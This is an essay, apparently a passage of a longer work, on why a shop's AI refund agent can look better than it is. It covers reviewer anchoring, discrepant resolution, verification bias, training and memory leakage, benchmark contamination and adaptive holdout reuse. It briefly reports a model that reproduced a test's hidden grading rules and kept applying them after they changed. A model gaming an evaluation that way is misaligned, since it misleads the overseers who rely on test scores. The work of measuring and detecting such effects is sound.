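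Participants often knew more than a yes or no could convey. Combining their probabilities and recalibrating them using the feedback images reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Refund errors differ from blast cells, and blast cells made up at least 10% of the images in all of these experiments. But at a promotion threshold of 98% agreement, errors would be rarer still, unless reviewers were missing most of them.

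A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Someone who reads "refund $80" starts by asking whether $80 is acceptable, while someone with a blank form has to look up the policy. At Meta, the first reviewer labels each conversation without seeing the automated judge's answer. Luo and Gao give anchoring as a reason for this rule but do not measure the size of the effect. FDA similarly objects to comparing a new medical test with a procedure that uses the new test's result, because the comparison will probably favour the new test. The refund shop's review makes the same kind of comparison, since the final version starts from the agent's proposal. For a small sample, the shop could ask reviewers to decide before they see the proposal.

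**Proposals that are mostly right.** A refund proposal has several parts, such as the amount, the payment method and the message to the customer, and it is wrong if any part is wrong. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule when they judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. Five language models scored each sentence of summaries that people had already labelled. The human labels matched the average sentence score better than the lowest one for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five models on the other two. People seemed to pass summaries that were mostly right.

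On the four datasets, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A person checked 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The reviewer at the refund shop could similarly miss a wrong payment method because the amount was correct and the message was polite.

Reviewer sensitivity may therefore fall just as the agent gets better. Suppose the agent halves its errors, from 966 to 483 a month, and reviewers, now finding fewer problems, catch 40% of them instead of 60%. They catch 193 errors and change 95 correct proposals, so the agreement rate rises to 97.1%. It would have been 96.2% if sensitivity had not changed. Errors that reach customers fall by only a quarter, from 386 to 290, although the agent makes half as many. Training on corrections can lower sensitivity further if the agent keeps making the errors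 that reviewers overlook. Planting known errors is one way to check whether this has happened.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

A manager who doubts the reviewers might ask a senior colleague to look again at the disputed cases. Medical laboratories have long done something similar, under the name *discrepant resolution* or discrepant analysis. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, discussed the technique in the Lancet after many researchers had used it to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. It works as follows:

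1. Researchers run the new test and an older test on every patient.
2. Where the two disagree, they run a third test, the resolver.
3. If the resolver sides with the new test, they change the older test's result to match. If it sides with the older test, they leave the disagreement in place.
4. They recalculate the agreement rate from the revised results.

Nobody rechecks the cases where the tests agreed, so a disagreement can become an agreement but never the reverse. The revised rate is therefore never lower than the original. Among FDA's 220 patients, the tests disagreed on 9, and the resolver sided with the new test on 8 of them, which raised agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But the new test was actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%.

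FDA remarks that even a coin flip would improve agreement if it served as the resolver. Let A be the original agreement rate and q the share of disagreements in which the adjudicator sides with the agent. The revised rate is

A + q × (1 − A).

If an adjudicator at the refund shop settled each of the 670 disagreements by flipping a coin, about 335 would go the agent's way. The agreement rate would rise from 93.3% to about 96.7%, although nobody would have learned anything about the refunds. A second round of coin flips over the remaining 335 would raise it to about 98.3%, past the threshold for promotion.

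A perfect adjudicator would distort the rate less, but the result would still be misleading. In 90 of the 670 disagreements, the agent's proposal was correct. Reclassifying these as successes raises the rate to 94.2%, which is further from the agent's true accuracy of 90.3%. The rate is too high because the 386 errors that reviewers accepted still count as successes.

*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that this technique, which retests only the results on which two tests disagree, usually makes a laboratory test look better than it is. Researchers still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that after only discrepant results were retested, agreement on positive cases "improved to 95.3%". *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory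 Panel* also describes a third test run only on the 86 disputed results. It matched the new test in 55 of them, but the researchers did not reclassify any result, because the third test could be wrong too and they had used it only where the others disagreed.

AI evaluation has the same problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could trick AI models into helping with weapons or cyberattacks. An automated evaluator decided whether each attempt had succeeded. To check it, team members labelled 600 attempts and disagreed with the evaluator on 84, which is 86% agreement. They then labelled those 84 again, seeing only the request and the model's response, not the evaluator's verdict or the earlier label. The second pass reversed 18 of the human labels, which raised agreement to 89%.

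Hiding the earlier verdicts protected the second pass from anchoring. But the team did not recheck the 516 attempts on which the evaluator and the first labeller had agreed. If a second look had reversed 18 of those, or 3.5%, the gain would have disappeared. Such reversals are quite possible, since two labellers who judged the same attempts did not always agree (kappa 0.80). An error of a few points matters little for a leaderboard on which some models failed hundreds of times and others not at all, but it could change the decision about a refund agent one point short of promotion.

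The remedy is to recheck some of the agreed cases too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier with suggesting in 1998 that researchers apply the resolver to a random sample of agreed cases, and shows how to calculate accuracy from the results. FDA holds that estimates are unbiased only if the resolver is itself a reference standard and checks at least a subset of the agreed cases. For the refund shop, the resolver might be a policy specialist who has the full order history and does not know what the agent or the reviewer decided.

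Suppose the specialist rechecks all 670 disagreements and a random sample of 500 of the 9,330 accepted proposals. The specialist finds that the agent was wrong in 580 of the disagreements and in 21 of the sampled proposals. That 4.2% error rate in the sample suggests about 392 errors in all 9,330 accepted proposals. The agent's estimated true error rate is then (580 + 392) / 10,000 = 9.7%, with a margin of about 1.6 points either way. The shop can also estimate reviewer sensitivity, since reviewers caught 580 of an estimated 972 errors.

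### Cases that nobody reviews

The agreement rate covers only cases in which the agent made a proposal and a person judged it. If the agent can hand difficult requests to a person without proposing anything, those requests may drop out of the count. Suppose it hands over 500 of the 10,000 requests, including 300 on which a reviewer would have disagreed with its proposal. That leaves 370 disagreements in 9,500 cases, and the agreement rate rises from 93.3% to 96.1% even though the agent's proposals are no better.

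Passing on difficult requests may be good behaviour, but it changes what the rate describes. For diagnostic tests that sometimes give an unclear result, FDA suggests that one way to include those cases is to calculate performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. The shop could likewise count the 500 requests the agent passed on first as disagreements and then as agreements, which gives agreement rates of 91.3% and 96.3%.

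Promotion removes many more cases from review. Suppose the shop lets the agent act alone whenever it reports high confidence. The agent then handles 8,000 requests a month by itself and sends 2,000 uncertain ones to reviewers, who accept 1,700. The agreement rate on reviewed cases is 85%. From the records alone, we can tell only that the rate for the whole month is between 17%, if reviewers would have rejected all of the other 8,000, and 97%, if they would have accepted them all. Choi and colleagues derive such limits for any partial audit.

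An agent is probably right more often when it is confident, but its confidence can be badly wrong. When Choi and colleagues gave eight models questions that combined text and images, all eight were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points. An audit that concentrates on uncertain answers will tend to miss confident mistakes, as will Ou's approval gate. If the refund shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an agent with the old rule in its instructions will be confidently wrong about every return made on days 15 through 30.

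Statisticians call this *verification bias*: the decision about which cases to check depends on something connected with the result. The shop can correct for it by choosing some of the confident cases at random and weighting each reviewed case by its chance of selection. Let N be the number of all cases and rᵢ the probability that case i went to a reviewer. Let dᵢ be 1 if the reviewer disagreed and 0 otherwise. Then

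estimated disagreement rate = (1 / N) × Σ (dᵢ / rᵢ),

where the sum runs over the reviewed cases. A case with a 5% chance of review counts twenty times, because it stands for nineteen others that nobody saw.

Suppose the shop still reviews all 2,000 uncertain requests and adds 400 of the 8,000 confident ones, chosen at random. Reviewers disagree with 300 of the uncertain proposals and 12 of the confident ones. Pooling the 2,400 reviewed cases gives 312 disagreements and an agreement rate of 87%. With weights, each sampled confident request represents 20, so the 12 disagreements count as 240, the total is 540, and the estimated agreement rate is 94.6%. The margin of error is about 1.3 points. Only reviewing more confident requests would reduce it, because every uncertain request has already been reviewed.

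The method uses the agent's confidence only to sort cases into groups, so the confidence doesn't have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues tested the method on exam questions with known answers, repeatedly drawing small samples to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy. The estimates showed almost no systematic error. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each confidence group and 2.5 points when they took more from the larger groups. Equal numbers worked worse because most answers fell into a few groups, and too few of those answers were checked.

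Weighting recovers the agreement rate that the shop would have found by reviewing every case. It does not find the errors that reviewers miss, so the shop would still need a specialist's check to estimate the true error rate. Weighting also fails if reviewers pick the cases that interest them, because nobody then knows how likely each case was to be picked. If the shop stops all review after promotion, there are no reviewed cases to weight. The manager would have to rely on complaints, and a customer who receives $80 in cash instead of store credit is unlikely to complain.

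## Leakage: measuring on cases the model has already learned from

Suppose the refund shop fine-tunes its agent on the 670 corrections. An engineer then checks whether the training worked in the quickest way, by running the new version on the same month of requests and counting how often its proposals match the reviewers' final versions. This is the simplest form of leakage, because the model has already learned from those versions. Review logs can cause several other forms that are harder to notice.

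### Three agreement rates for one agent

Suppose training taught the agent only the reviewers' answers to 600 of the 670 corrected cases, so it handles every other request as before. If the engineer re-scores the old month, 70 disagreements remain and the agreement rate is 99.3%.

Suppose a fifth of the next month's 10,000 requests are near-copies of old ones, with the same product, delay and complaint but a different customer. If these 2,000 requests are a fair sample of the old month and the agent reuses its memorised answers, reviewers disagree with 0.7% of its proposals on them, or 14. On the other 8,000, the disagreement rate is still 6.7%, which adds 536. The total is 550 disagreements, so the agreement rate is 94.5%.

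The shop might also start sending the agent kinds of requests that aren't in the log, such as returns of made-to-order furniture. Training hasn't changed how the agent handles these, so if the original agent would have reached 93.3% on them, the new one would too.

| Cases used for measurement | Disagreements per 10,000 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| The old month, re-scored | 70 | 99.3% |
| A new month, one fifth near-copies | 550 | 94.5% |
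| New kinds of request | 670 | 93.3% |

After a promotion the agent acts alone on future requests, so the manager needs the rate on those requests. That rate is 94.5% if they resemble next month's and 93.3% if they are of new kinds. The 99.3% is irrelevant to the decision because it comes from the old month's requests, which the shop will never process again, but it is the only one of the three figures above the 98% threshold.

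If a share r of future requests are near-copies, the agreement rate is 93.3% plus 6 points times r. It reaches 98% when r is about 78%, so an agent that had learned nothing general would deserve promotion only where near-copies made up at least that share of requests.

### How answers reach the model

Testing a model on a case it was trained on is the most direct form of leakage, and probably the most damaging. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage on eight tabular datasets. The kinds that used the correct answers or reused test cases directly inflated scores the most, and the most consistently. Fine-tuning an agent on a reviewer's correction and then testing it on the same case does both.

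Near-copies of training cases cause a milder form of the same problem, and they can be very common. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, 35.2% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The share was 69% for invoices and 7% for emails. Refund requests that customers submit through a form may repeat as often as the invoices, while free-text complaints may repeat less, like the emails.

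Records that don't look alike can still share a customer, a policy clause or a reviewer. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured the effect of shared patients on models that predicted whether someone in intensive care would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases by risk, was 0.887 when the training data included other hours from the test patients, and 0.740 on the same test hours when it included only other patients. Hendel had filled gaps in the data with each patient's last measurement, which made patients easy to recognise. Without the filling-in, the difference shrank from 0.147 to 0.031. A refund model could similarly learn that one customer's complaints usually end in store credit, or that one reviewer always rounds partial refunds up.

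Later information can reach earlier cases. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage, calls this look-ahead leakage and gives the example of a laboratory result recorded after the moment of prediction. At the refund shop, a record might include the warehouse's inspection note, written a week after the agent made its proposal. Random splits cause the same problem less visibly. If the shop changes its return period on the 15th, a random split puts some requests from the 20th in the training data and some from the 16th in the test data. The model then applies the new rule to requests from the 16th using what it learned from requests on the 20th, which no agent could have known on the 16th.

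Engineers who want more training data often have a language model write variations on real cases. If the agent trains on twenty variations of the jacket case, moving the original to the test set doesn't prevent leakage. NVIDIA's question rewriter had this weakness because its training and test examples all came from the same four cases.

Decision memory can cause leakage even when the model's weights don't change. If the engineer replays the jacket case with memory switched on, the software's search for similar past cases finds the jacket case itself and shows the agent the reviewer's answer. Deleting that record first may not be enough, because related cases can also reveal the answer. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that use notes from other contests to compete in online machine-learning contests. Some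 evaluations excluded the tested contest by name, but this can leave in notes from other contests in the same series. One winning entry in the second edition of a mathematics contest reused code from the winning solution to the first, so notes on the second edition would give away part of the answer to the first. Similarly, deleting the refund shop's jacket case would leave the later coat case in memory, and the agent handled the coat correctly only because it had seen the jacket case.

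*EvoWeave* (2026) carefully tests an agent that learns as it works. The agent stores its experience as it goes through a series of test tasks, but no task repeats and the official evaluator's verdicts never enter its memory. The refund shop's decision memory consists almost entirely of such verdicts, because the shop uses the reviewer's corrections both to teach the agent and to grade it.

An agent may also ignore what the software shows it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tracked three memory systems across 8,000 attempts at programming tasks. Most of the stored entries that reached the agents were irrelevant, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. The share of tasks solved stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the share without memory. A leaked correction in an agent's memory can therefore have little effect on its score, but a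 near-identical past case is about the easiest kind of entry to use.

Information can leak even if no test case enters training or memory, because engineers who test many versions of an agent on the same cases tend to keep the versions that score best on them.

### Evidence from science and benchmarks

Leakage has misled researchers in many fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 papers that reported errors in the use of machine learning across 17 fields. All 20 described leakage, and the errors affected 329 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed four studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Three had handled missing data in a way that mixed training and test cases, and the fourth used predictors that stood in for the outcome.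 With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, because they were in the code and data.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so researchers write new questions instead. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. A lower score on GSM1k could still have meant that its problems were harder, so they also gave both sets to people. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.

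The most affected models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old test's text also tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. A model that had memorised part of the test could still be able to solve new problems. For example, a small model called Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

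In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies made little difference to the score, but about a hundred raised it sharply. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. An agent that learned this way would do worse than the refund agent in the example, because its memorised answers would not help even with near-copies of the cases it had seen.

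In another experiment, with different models and tasks, leaked answers still raised accuracy after the tasks were reworded. For *LeakScale* (2026), Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task. Singh fine-tuned pairs of models so that one model in each pair had learned the answer to a given task and the other had not. Learning the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks, 3.2 to 10.3 on paraphrases, and 2.8 to 5.6 on versions with a different data layout or programming interface. Because the answers were arbitrary, better programming could not explain the gains on reworded tasks.

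Training on examples from a test can also raise a model's score on other questions from that test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on "semantic duplicates" of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. These duplicates pose the same underlying problem as a test question in different words. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had never seen. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions barely changed the score. Even when only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, which the researchers estimate is a realistic rate, accuracy on unseen questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

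Scores on related tests mostly did not rise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the model was close to guessing on the test that the researchers paired with MuSR. Still, the refund agent could plausibly show the same pattern. The assumption that it learned nothing general is too harsh, because training on corrections might teach it something real about refund requests without making it any better at warranty claims.

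The effect on rankings is less consistent. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original and paraphrased questions. Models that others had deliberately trained on test questions scored about 19 points higher on the originals, after adjustment for differences in difficulty, while two models trained only on legitimate data showed no such advantage. But the two versions of the questions ranked 47 public models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997, apparently because most of these models had benefited about equally.

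*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that leakage had helped one model far more than the three others it tested. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write out further test questions with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one programming test this way. Its average over 20 tests was 85.17, the best of the four, but fell to 68.55, the worst, when the researchers gave no credit for questions it had reproduced. The lower figure understates the model's ability, because it could surely have solved some of those questions anyway.

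Comparing the refund agent's old and new versions would be just as unfair. Only the new version has learned from the corrections, so it would score higher on the old month's requests even if it were no better on new ones.

**Leakage into the judge.** The tool that scores a model can also be fitted to the cases used to check it. For *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), Alam built an automatic labeller to decide whether a chatbot's answers were unfair to a social group. It matched a person's judgement on 95 of 100 answers. After Alam adjusted its rules, it matched on all 100, a figure the paper describes as "optimistic as fitted to those rows".

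Alam later drew 120 answers from the data behind the paper's results and labelled them without seeing the labeller's output. The labeller's final version agreed with Alam on 104 of them, or 86.7%. Fitting may not explain the whole gap, since the new answers came from different experiments and the person labelling the first 100 could see the labeller's output. Alam then found more mistakes in a separate sample but didn't revise the rules to fit it, because that would have repeated the error. If the refund shop used an automatic scorer to help decide promotion, it would need to check the scorer in the same way, on cases that nobody had used to tune it.

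### Do recurring cases count?

The manager might object that recurring requests are part of the job. If a fifth of customers ask the same things every month, an agent that has memorised the answers does save the reviewers work, and removing those requests from the test would make the agent look worse than it is.

This is right as long as the stream of requests is stable. Kapoor and Narayanan usually count dependence between training and test data as leakage, but make an exception if the cases a claim is about are linked to the training data in the same way. Hendel similarly advises testing on new patients if the model is meant for them, but lets a model meant for known patients train on their records, provided it uses only what was available before each prediction. When Hendel limited training to each test patient's earlier hours, the advantage of 0.147 disappeared. In the refund example,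 94.5% is therefore a fair estimate for next month, and the near-copies should be counted. Re-scoring the old month can't be justified in this way, because it would mean assuming that every request is a repeat.

The objection fails when promotion widens what the agent handles. A manager who sees 94.5%, or a higher rate from a month with more repeats, may let the agent take on furniture, larger amounts or customers in another country. The share of near-copies then falls, and the rate on the added requests is 93.3% or whatever the agent can manage without memorised answers. An agent whose tasks stay the same can also lose the benefit if repeats become rare, as they would once the shop had dealt with the faulty headphones.

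A model can also keep giving memorised answers after the rules behind them change. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Kimi K3.1, which stated a programming test's hidden grading rules as if they were part of its instructions. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept following the old rule. The refund agent might likewise keep applying the 30-day limit after the shop had shortened it to 14, so the recurring cases that had raised its agreement rate would now lower it.

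The manager can report two rates, one for requests with a close match in the training records and one for the rest, to avoid arguing over which cases should count. If the agent scores 99.3% on the first group and 93.3% on the second, readers can calculate the overall rate for a different mix. The second rate is the better guide to how the agent would perform in a wider role, though furniture returns may still be harder than unfamiliar requests about jackets.

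### Detecting leakage

The shop holds its own training records, while people who test public models have to infer leakage from a model's behaviour. Developers can obscure the signs, even by accident. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten detection methods and reports that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, conceals earlier contamination.

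Engineers with access to the records can search for overlap between training and test cases. Matching by case number finds only repeats of the same record, and matching by shared wording finds little more. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to semantic duplicates they had already confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. On one of their two programming tests, all the filters together removed 0.6%. They had found the duplicates by comparing numerical representations of meaning and having a language model judge the closest pairs. The language model still missed 17% to 30% of the pairs in which the training example posed a broader problem that included the test question. A search at the refund shop could similarly miss that a jacket case and a kettle case depend on the same clause about late returns.

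Engineers can instead compare scores on old and new cases, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. The refund agent scores 99.3% on old cases and 94.5% on new ones, a gap of 4.8 points. Part of the gap could arise because the new month's cases are harder, so the engineer should also run the untrained version on both months. Xiao and Cheng needed the same kind of control because, on one benchmark, paraphrasing made the questions harder, and even models with no leaked questions scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. If the untrained refund agent scores 93.3% in both months, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. But 4.8 points still understates how much the agent has memorised, because the new month also contains near-copies of old cases. On new kinds of request, the gap is 6 points.

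Testing a model on reworded old cases takes less work than collecting new ones, but the test fails if the model trained on rewordings. Xiao and Cheng's paraphrase check missed every model in the group trained on paraphrased questions. Comparison with newly written questions did reveal the leakage, because those models scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases. An organization that fine-tuned its agent on synthetic variations of old cases would need real new requests to test for leakage.

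Training on older cases and testing on newer ones keeps later information out of training. Engineers sometimes estimate how much a random split inflates a model's score by comparing it with a split by time, but a single comparison is unreliable. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports that, for models that predict clicks, a random split raised AUC by about 0.014 on the first test day, but the difference ranged from −0.004 to 0.016 over four days.

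A split by time also leaves the same customers on both sides. In Hendel's data, 95% of hard drives and 75% of loans had records both before and after the cutoff. The advantage from shared drives fell only slightly, from 0.045 to 0.041, and the advantage from shared loans fell only from 0.061 to 0.043.

Splitting by customer removes that link but not the others. Forty people with the same faulty headphones are forty different customers, and a shop with six reviewers can't easily hold out a reviewer for every clause and product. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that dependence is hard to handle in general because the analyst may not know what links the cases. Hendel's partial check is to train a program to tell whether two records come from the same customer, patient or drive. If it succeeds, the records contain identifying information that a model could use. But this doesn't prove that a score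 is inflated, because the program recognised intensive-care patients almost perfectly even in the data where training on earlier hours gave no advantage.

Decision memory needs a separate check. The engineer can run the same new requests with memory on and off, but a higher score with memory on may not mean leakage. Jin and colleagues limited their agent's notes to contests that the test contests could not have influenced, and its average score still more than doubled. To tell help from leakage, the engineer has to check which stored cases the software retrieved for each request, and whether any came from that request or a later one.

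## Adaptive reuse: what repeated testing does to a holdout

A holdout can become a poor test even if no model has trained on it. Suppose the refund shop keeps 1,000 reviewed cases out of fine-tuning and decision memory. The engineers run a version of the agent on these cases, look at the agreement rate, adjust the agent's instructions and run it again. After twenty rounds they keep the version with the highest rate. Some of their adjustments made the agent better at refunds, but others only suited those 1,000 cases, so the agreement rate would probably be lower on new cases.

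### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated a common way of analysing data. An analyst begins with many variables that might predict an outcome, keeps those with a statistically significant link to it, and fits a regression model to them using the same data. Freedman's variables had no real relationship with the outcome, but the final model showed significant ones. At a 5% threshold, about five in every hundred unrelated variables pass the first step by chance. The second step doesn't remove them, because it uses the same data that produced the chance links.

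A holdout seems to prevent this, since the analyst can check each variable on separate data. But Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that the problem returns if the analyst then uses the same holdout to test the finished model. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case had 10,000 attributes, all of them random numbers, and a random label of +1 or −1. A simulated analyst then built a classifier in four steps:

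1. Calculate how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, separately in the training set and the holdout.
2. Keep an attribute if both correlations have the same sign and both are at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. From these, choose the k attributes with the strongest training correlations.
4. To classify a case, add up its chosen attributes, after reversing those with negative correlations, and predict +1 if the total is positive.

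With k = 500, the classifier was right on an average of over 63% of the holdout cases across 100 runs. The labels were random, so it could be right only half the time on new cases.

A short calculation shows where the 63% comes from. A useless attribute has about a 32% chance of a large enough correlation in the training set, and then about a 16% chance of one in the holdout with the same sign. About 5% of the attributes therefore pass, or 500 of the 10,000. Because the analyst kept only attributes that did well in the holdout, their correlations there average about 0.015 in the direction the classifier uses. Each attribute is almost worthless on its own, but the sum of all 500 leans towards the right label by about 7.6, with a random spread of about 22, so it has the correct sign 63% of the time.

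The analyst used the holdout only to check attributes, never to fit a model, which looks like good practice. The refund shop's engineers would be doing much the same if they tried hundreds of small changes to the agent's instructions, kept every change that raised agreement on both the training cases and the holdout, and then reported the final agreement rate on the holdout. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not solve the problem, because the same data would still be used both to choose and to test.

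### Why the usual guarantee fails

The usual guarantee covers a model that the engineers fixed before they drew the test cases. For one such model and n independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr(|holdout rate − future rate| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2τ²n),

where τ is the largest error the engineers are willing to accept. If they fix k models in advance, the chance that at least one of the k rates is off by τ or more is at most k times as large. This step is a *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

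Extra models cost little under this bound, because the right-hand side shrinks exponentially as n grows. To get every rate within two points with 95% confidence, the engineers need about 4,600 cases for one model and about 16,100 for 10,000 models. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and fewer cases are enough when rates are near 0% or 100%.)

The union bound also deals with the more familiar problem of testing many hypotheses. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) recalls a cartoon about testing many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one passes the 5% threshold. With twenty harmless colours, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers who plan in advance to test twenty colours can correct for this by using a threshold of 0.25% for each.

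That correction fails when later models depend on earlier answers. Suppose the engineers see that the first version of the refund agent scored 93.1% and design the second version in response. The score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the holdout, so the second version does too, and the engineers didn't fix it in advance. Counting only the versions they tested isn't enough, because the bound must also cover the different second version they would have built if the first had scored 94.0%.

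Dwork and colleagues therefore apply the union bound over every history of answers the engineers might have seen. If there are at most N possible histories, and for any one of them the next test would give a misleading answer with probability at most β, then the overall probability of a misleading answer is at most N × β. The table applies this to twenty tests at the refund shop, again for two-point accuracy with 95% confidence.

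| What the engineers learn after each test | Versions they might have built | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 tests are over | 20 | 8,400 |
| Pass or fail | about 1 million | 21,900 |
| The rate, to the nearest 0.1 points | about 10⁵⁷ | 169,000 |

The argument guarantees accuracy at these sizes, and a smaller holdout may work well enough in practice. But every row has the same number of tests, so the sizes differ only because of how much the engineers learn from each test.

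### Short answers and noisy answers

One way to protect a holdout is to limit what researchers learn from each test. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose telling researchers only whether a hypothesis passed, not how well it did, and stopping once a few have passed. If the refund shop's engineers stopped at the first pass, they would reach each later test only if every earlier version had failed. Only one history could lead to each test, so the million versions in the table would shrink to 20. With this method, the number of false hypotheses that researchers can safely reject grows exponentially with the number of cases in the holdout. They need a second holdout to measure how good the winner is.

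Yes-or-no answers also reveal little about the holdout when yeses are rare. Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm, SparseValidate, that gives such answers and stops after a set number of yeses. If a yes means that a model has overfitted, yeses will be rare as long as the engineers rarely overfit. There are about 167,000 possible sequences of a hundred answers with at most three yeses, compared with about 10³⁰ if there is no limit on yeses.

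Noise is the other form of protection. *Thresholdout*, the best-known algorithm from the same paper, gives numerical answers and works as follows:

1. The engineers choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The program holds the training cases and the holdout, and adds random noise to T.
2. The engineers submit a query, such as the share of cases that a version of the agent gets right.
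3. The program calculates the answer on the training cases and again on the holdout.
4. It compares the difference between these two answers with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for each query. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training answer.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout answer plus noise. It also takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
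6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose the shop sets T at four points. One version scores 94.5% on the training cases and 93.4% on the holdout. The gap is smaller than T, so the engineers see 94.5%, a figure they could have calculated themselves. Another version has memorised its training cases and scores 99.3% on them but 93.5% on the holdout. This gap is larger than T, so the program returns something like 93.9%, and the engineers lose one unit of budget.

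The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one case in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer (by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is small). The engineers therefore learn very little about any particular case and can't adapt the agent to its peculiarities. This protection weakens predictably with repeated use because the ε values of successive answers add up, but the budget keeps the total small.

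Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, all of Thresholdout's answers to m queries are within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B queries have overfitted the training set by more than τ/2. The holdout must contain at least

n = C × [ln(m/β) / τ²] × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

cases, where C is a constant. The part in square brackets is, apart from constants, the number of cases that m queries would need if the engineers had fixed them all in advance. The last part is the extra cost of adaptive queries, and it depends mostly on the budget. The total number of queries enters only through logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with n as long as B grows more slowly than n².

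The constants in the proof are far too large for the refund shop. They would require about 345 million holdout cases for 100 queries, a budget of 10 and accuracy to within two points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that these values are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used 10,000 holdout cases, a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, and these settings prevented the false 63%. The program's answers could still be wrong by up to four points, because it returns the training accuracy whenever that is within about four points of the holdout accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak but real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

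Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved a limit on adaptive queries. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² of them from n cases if the person asking is an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. Thresholdout can go beyond n² because it checks every query against the holdout but releases a holdout value, with noise, only when a query appears to have overfitted. A refund shop is unlikely to reach the limit, since n² is a million for 1,000 cases and the engineers aren't adversaries. But an ordinary holdout with exact answers can fail much sooner, and in the experiment with random data, 10,000 checks on 10,000 cases were enough to make it fail.

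### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit model after model and see a public score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) avoids the hardness result by requiring the leaderboard to give an accurate score only for the best model so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) notes that engineers also need only this when they choose settings for a model.

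The algorithm keeps a record of the best score. If a new model beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old one. With a half-point margin and a best rate of 93.3%, the leaderboard would show 93.3% for a version of the refund agent that scored 93.6%, and 94.0% for one that scored 94.0%. Engineers who make a series of tiny, lucky changes see the same score each time, so they can't tell which changes to keep. That would have stopped the analyst in the random-data experiment, who depended on thousands of very small correlations.

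### How much overfitting occurs in practice

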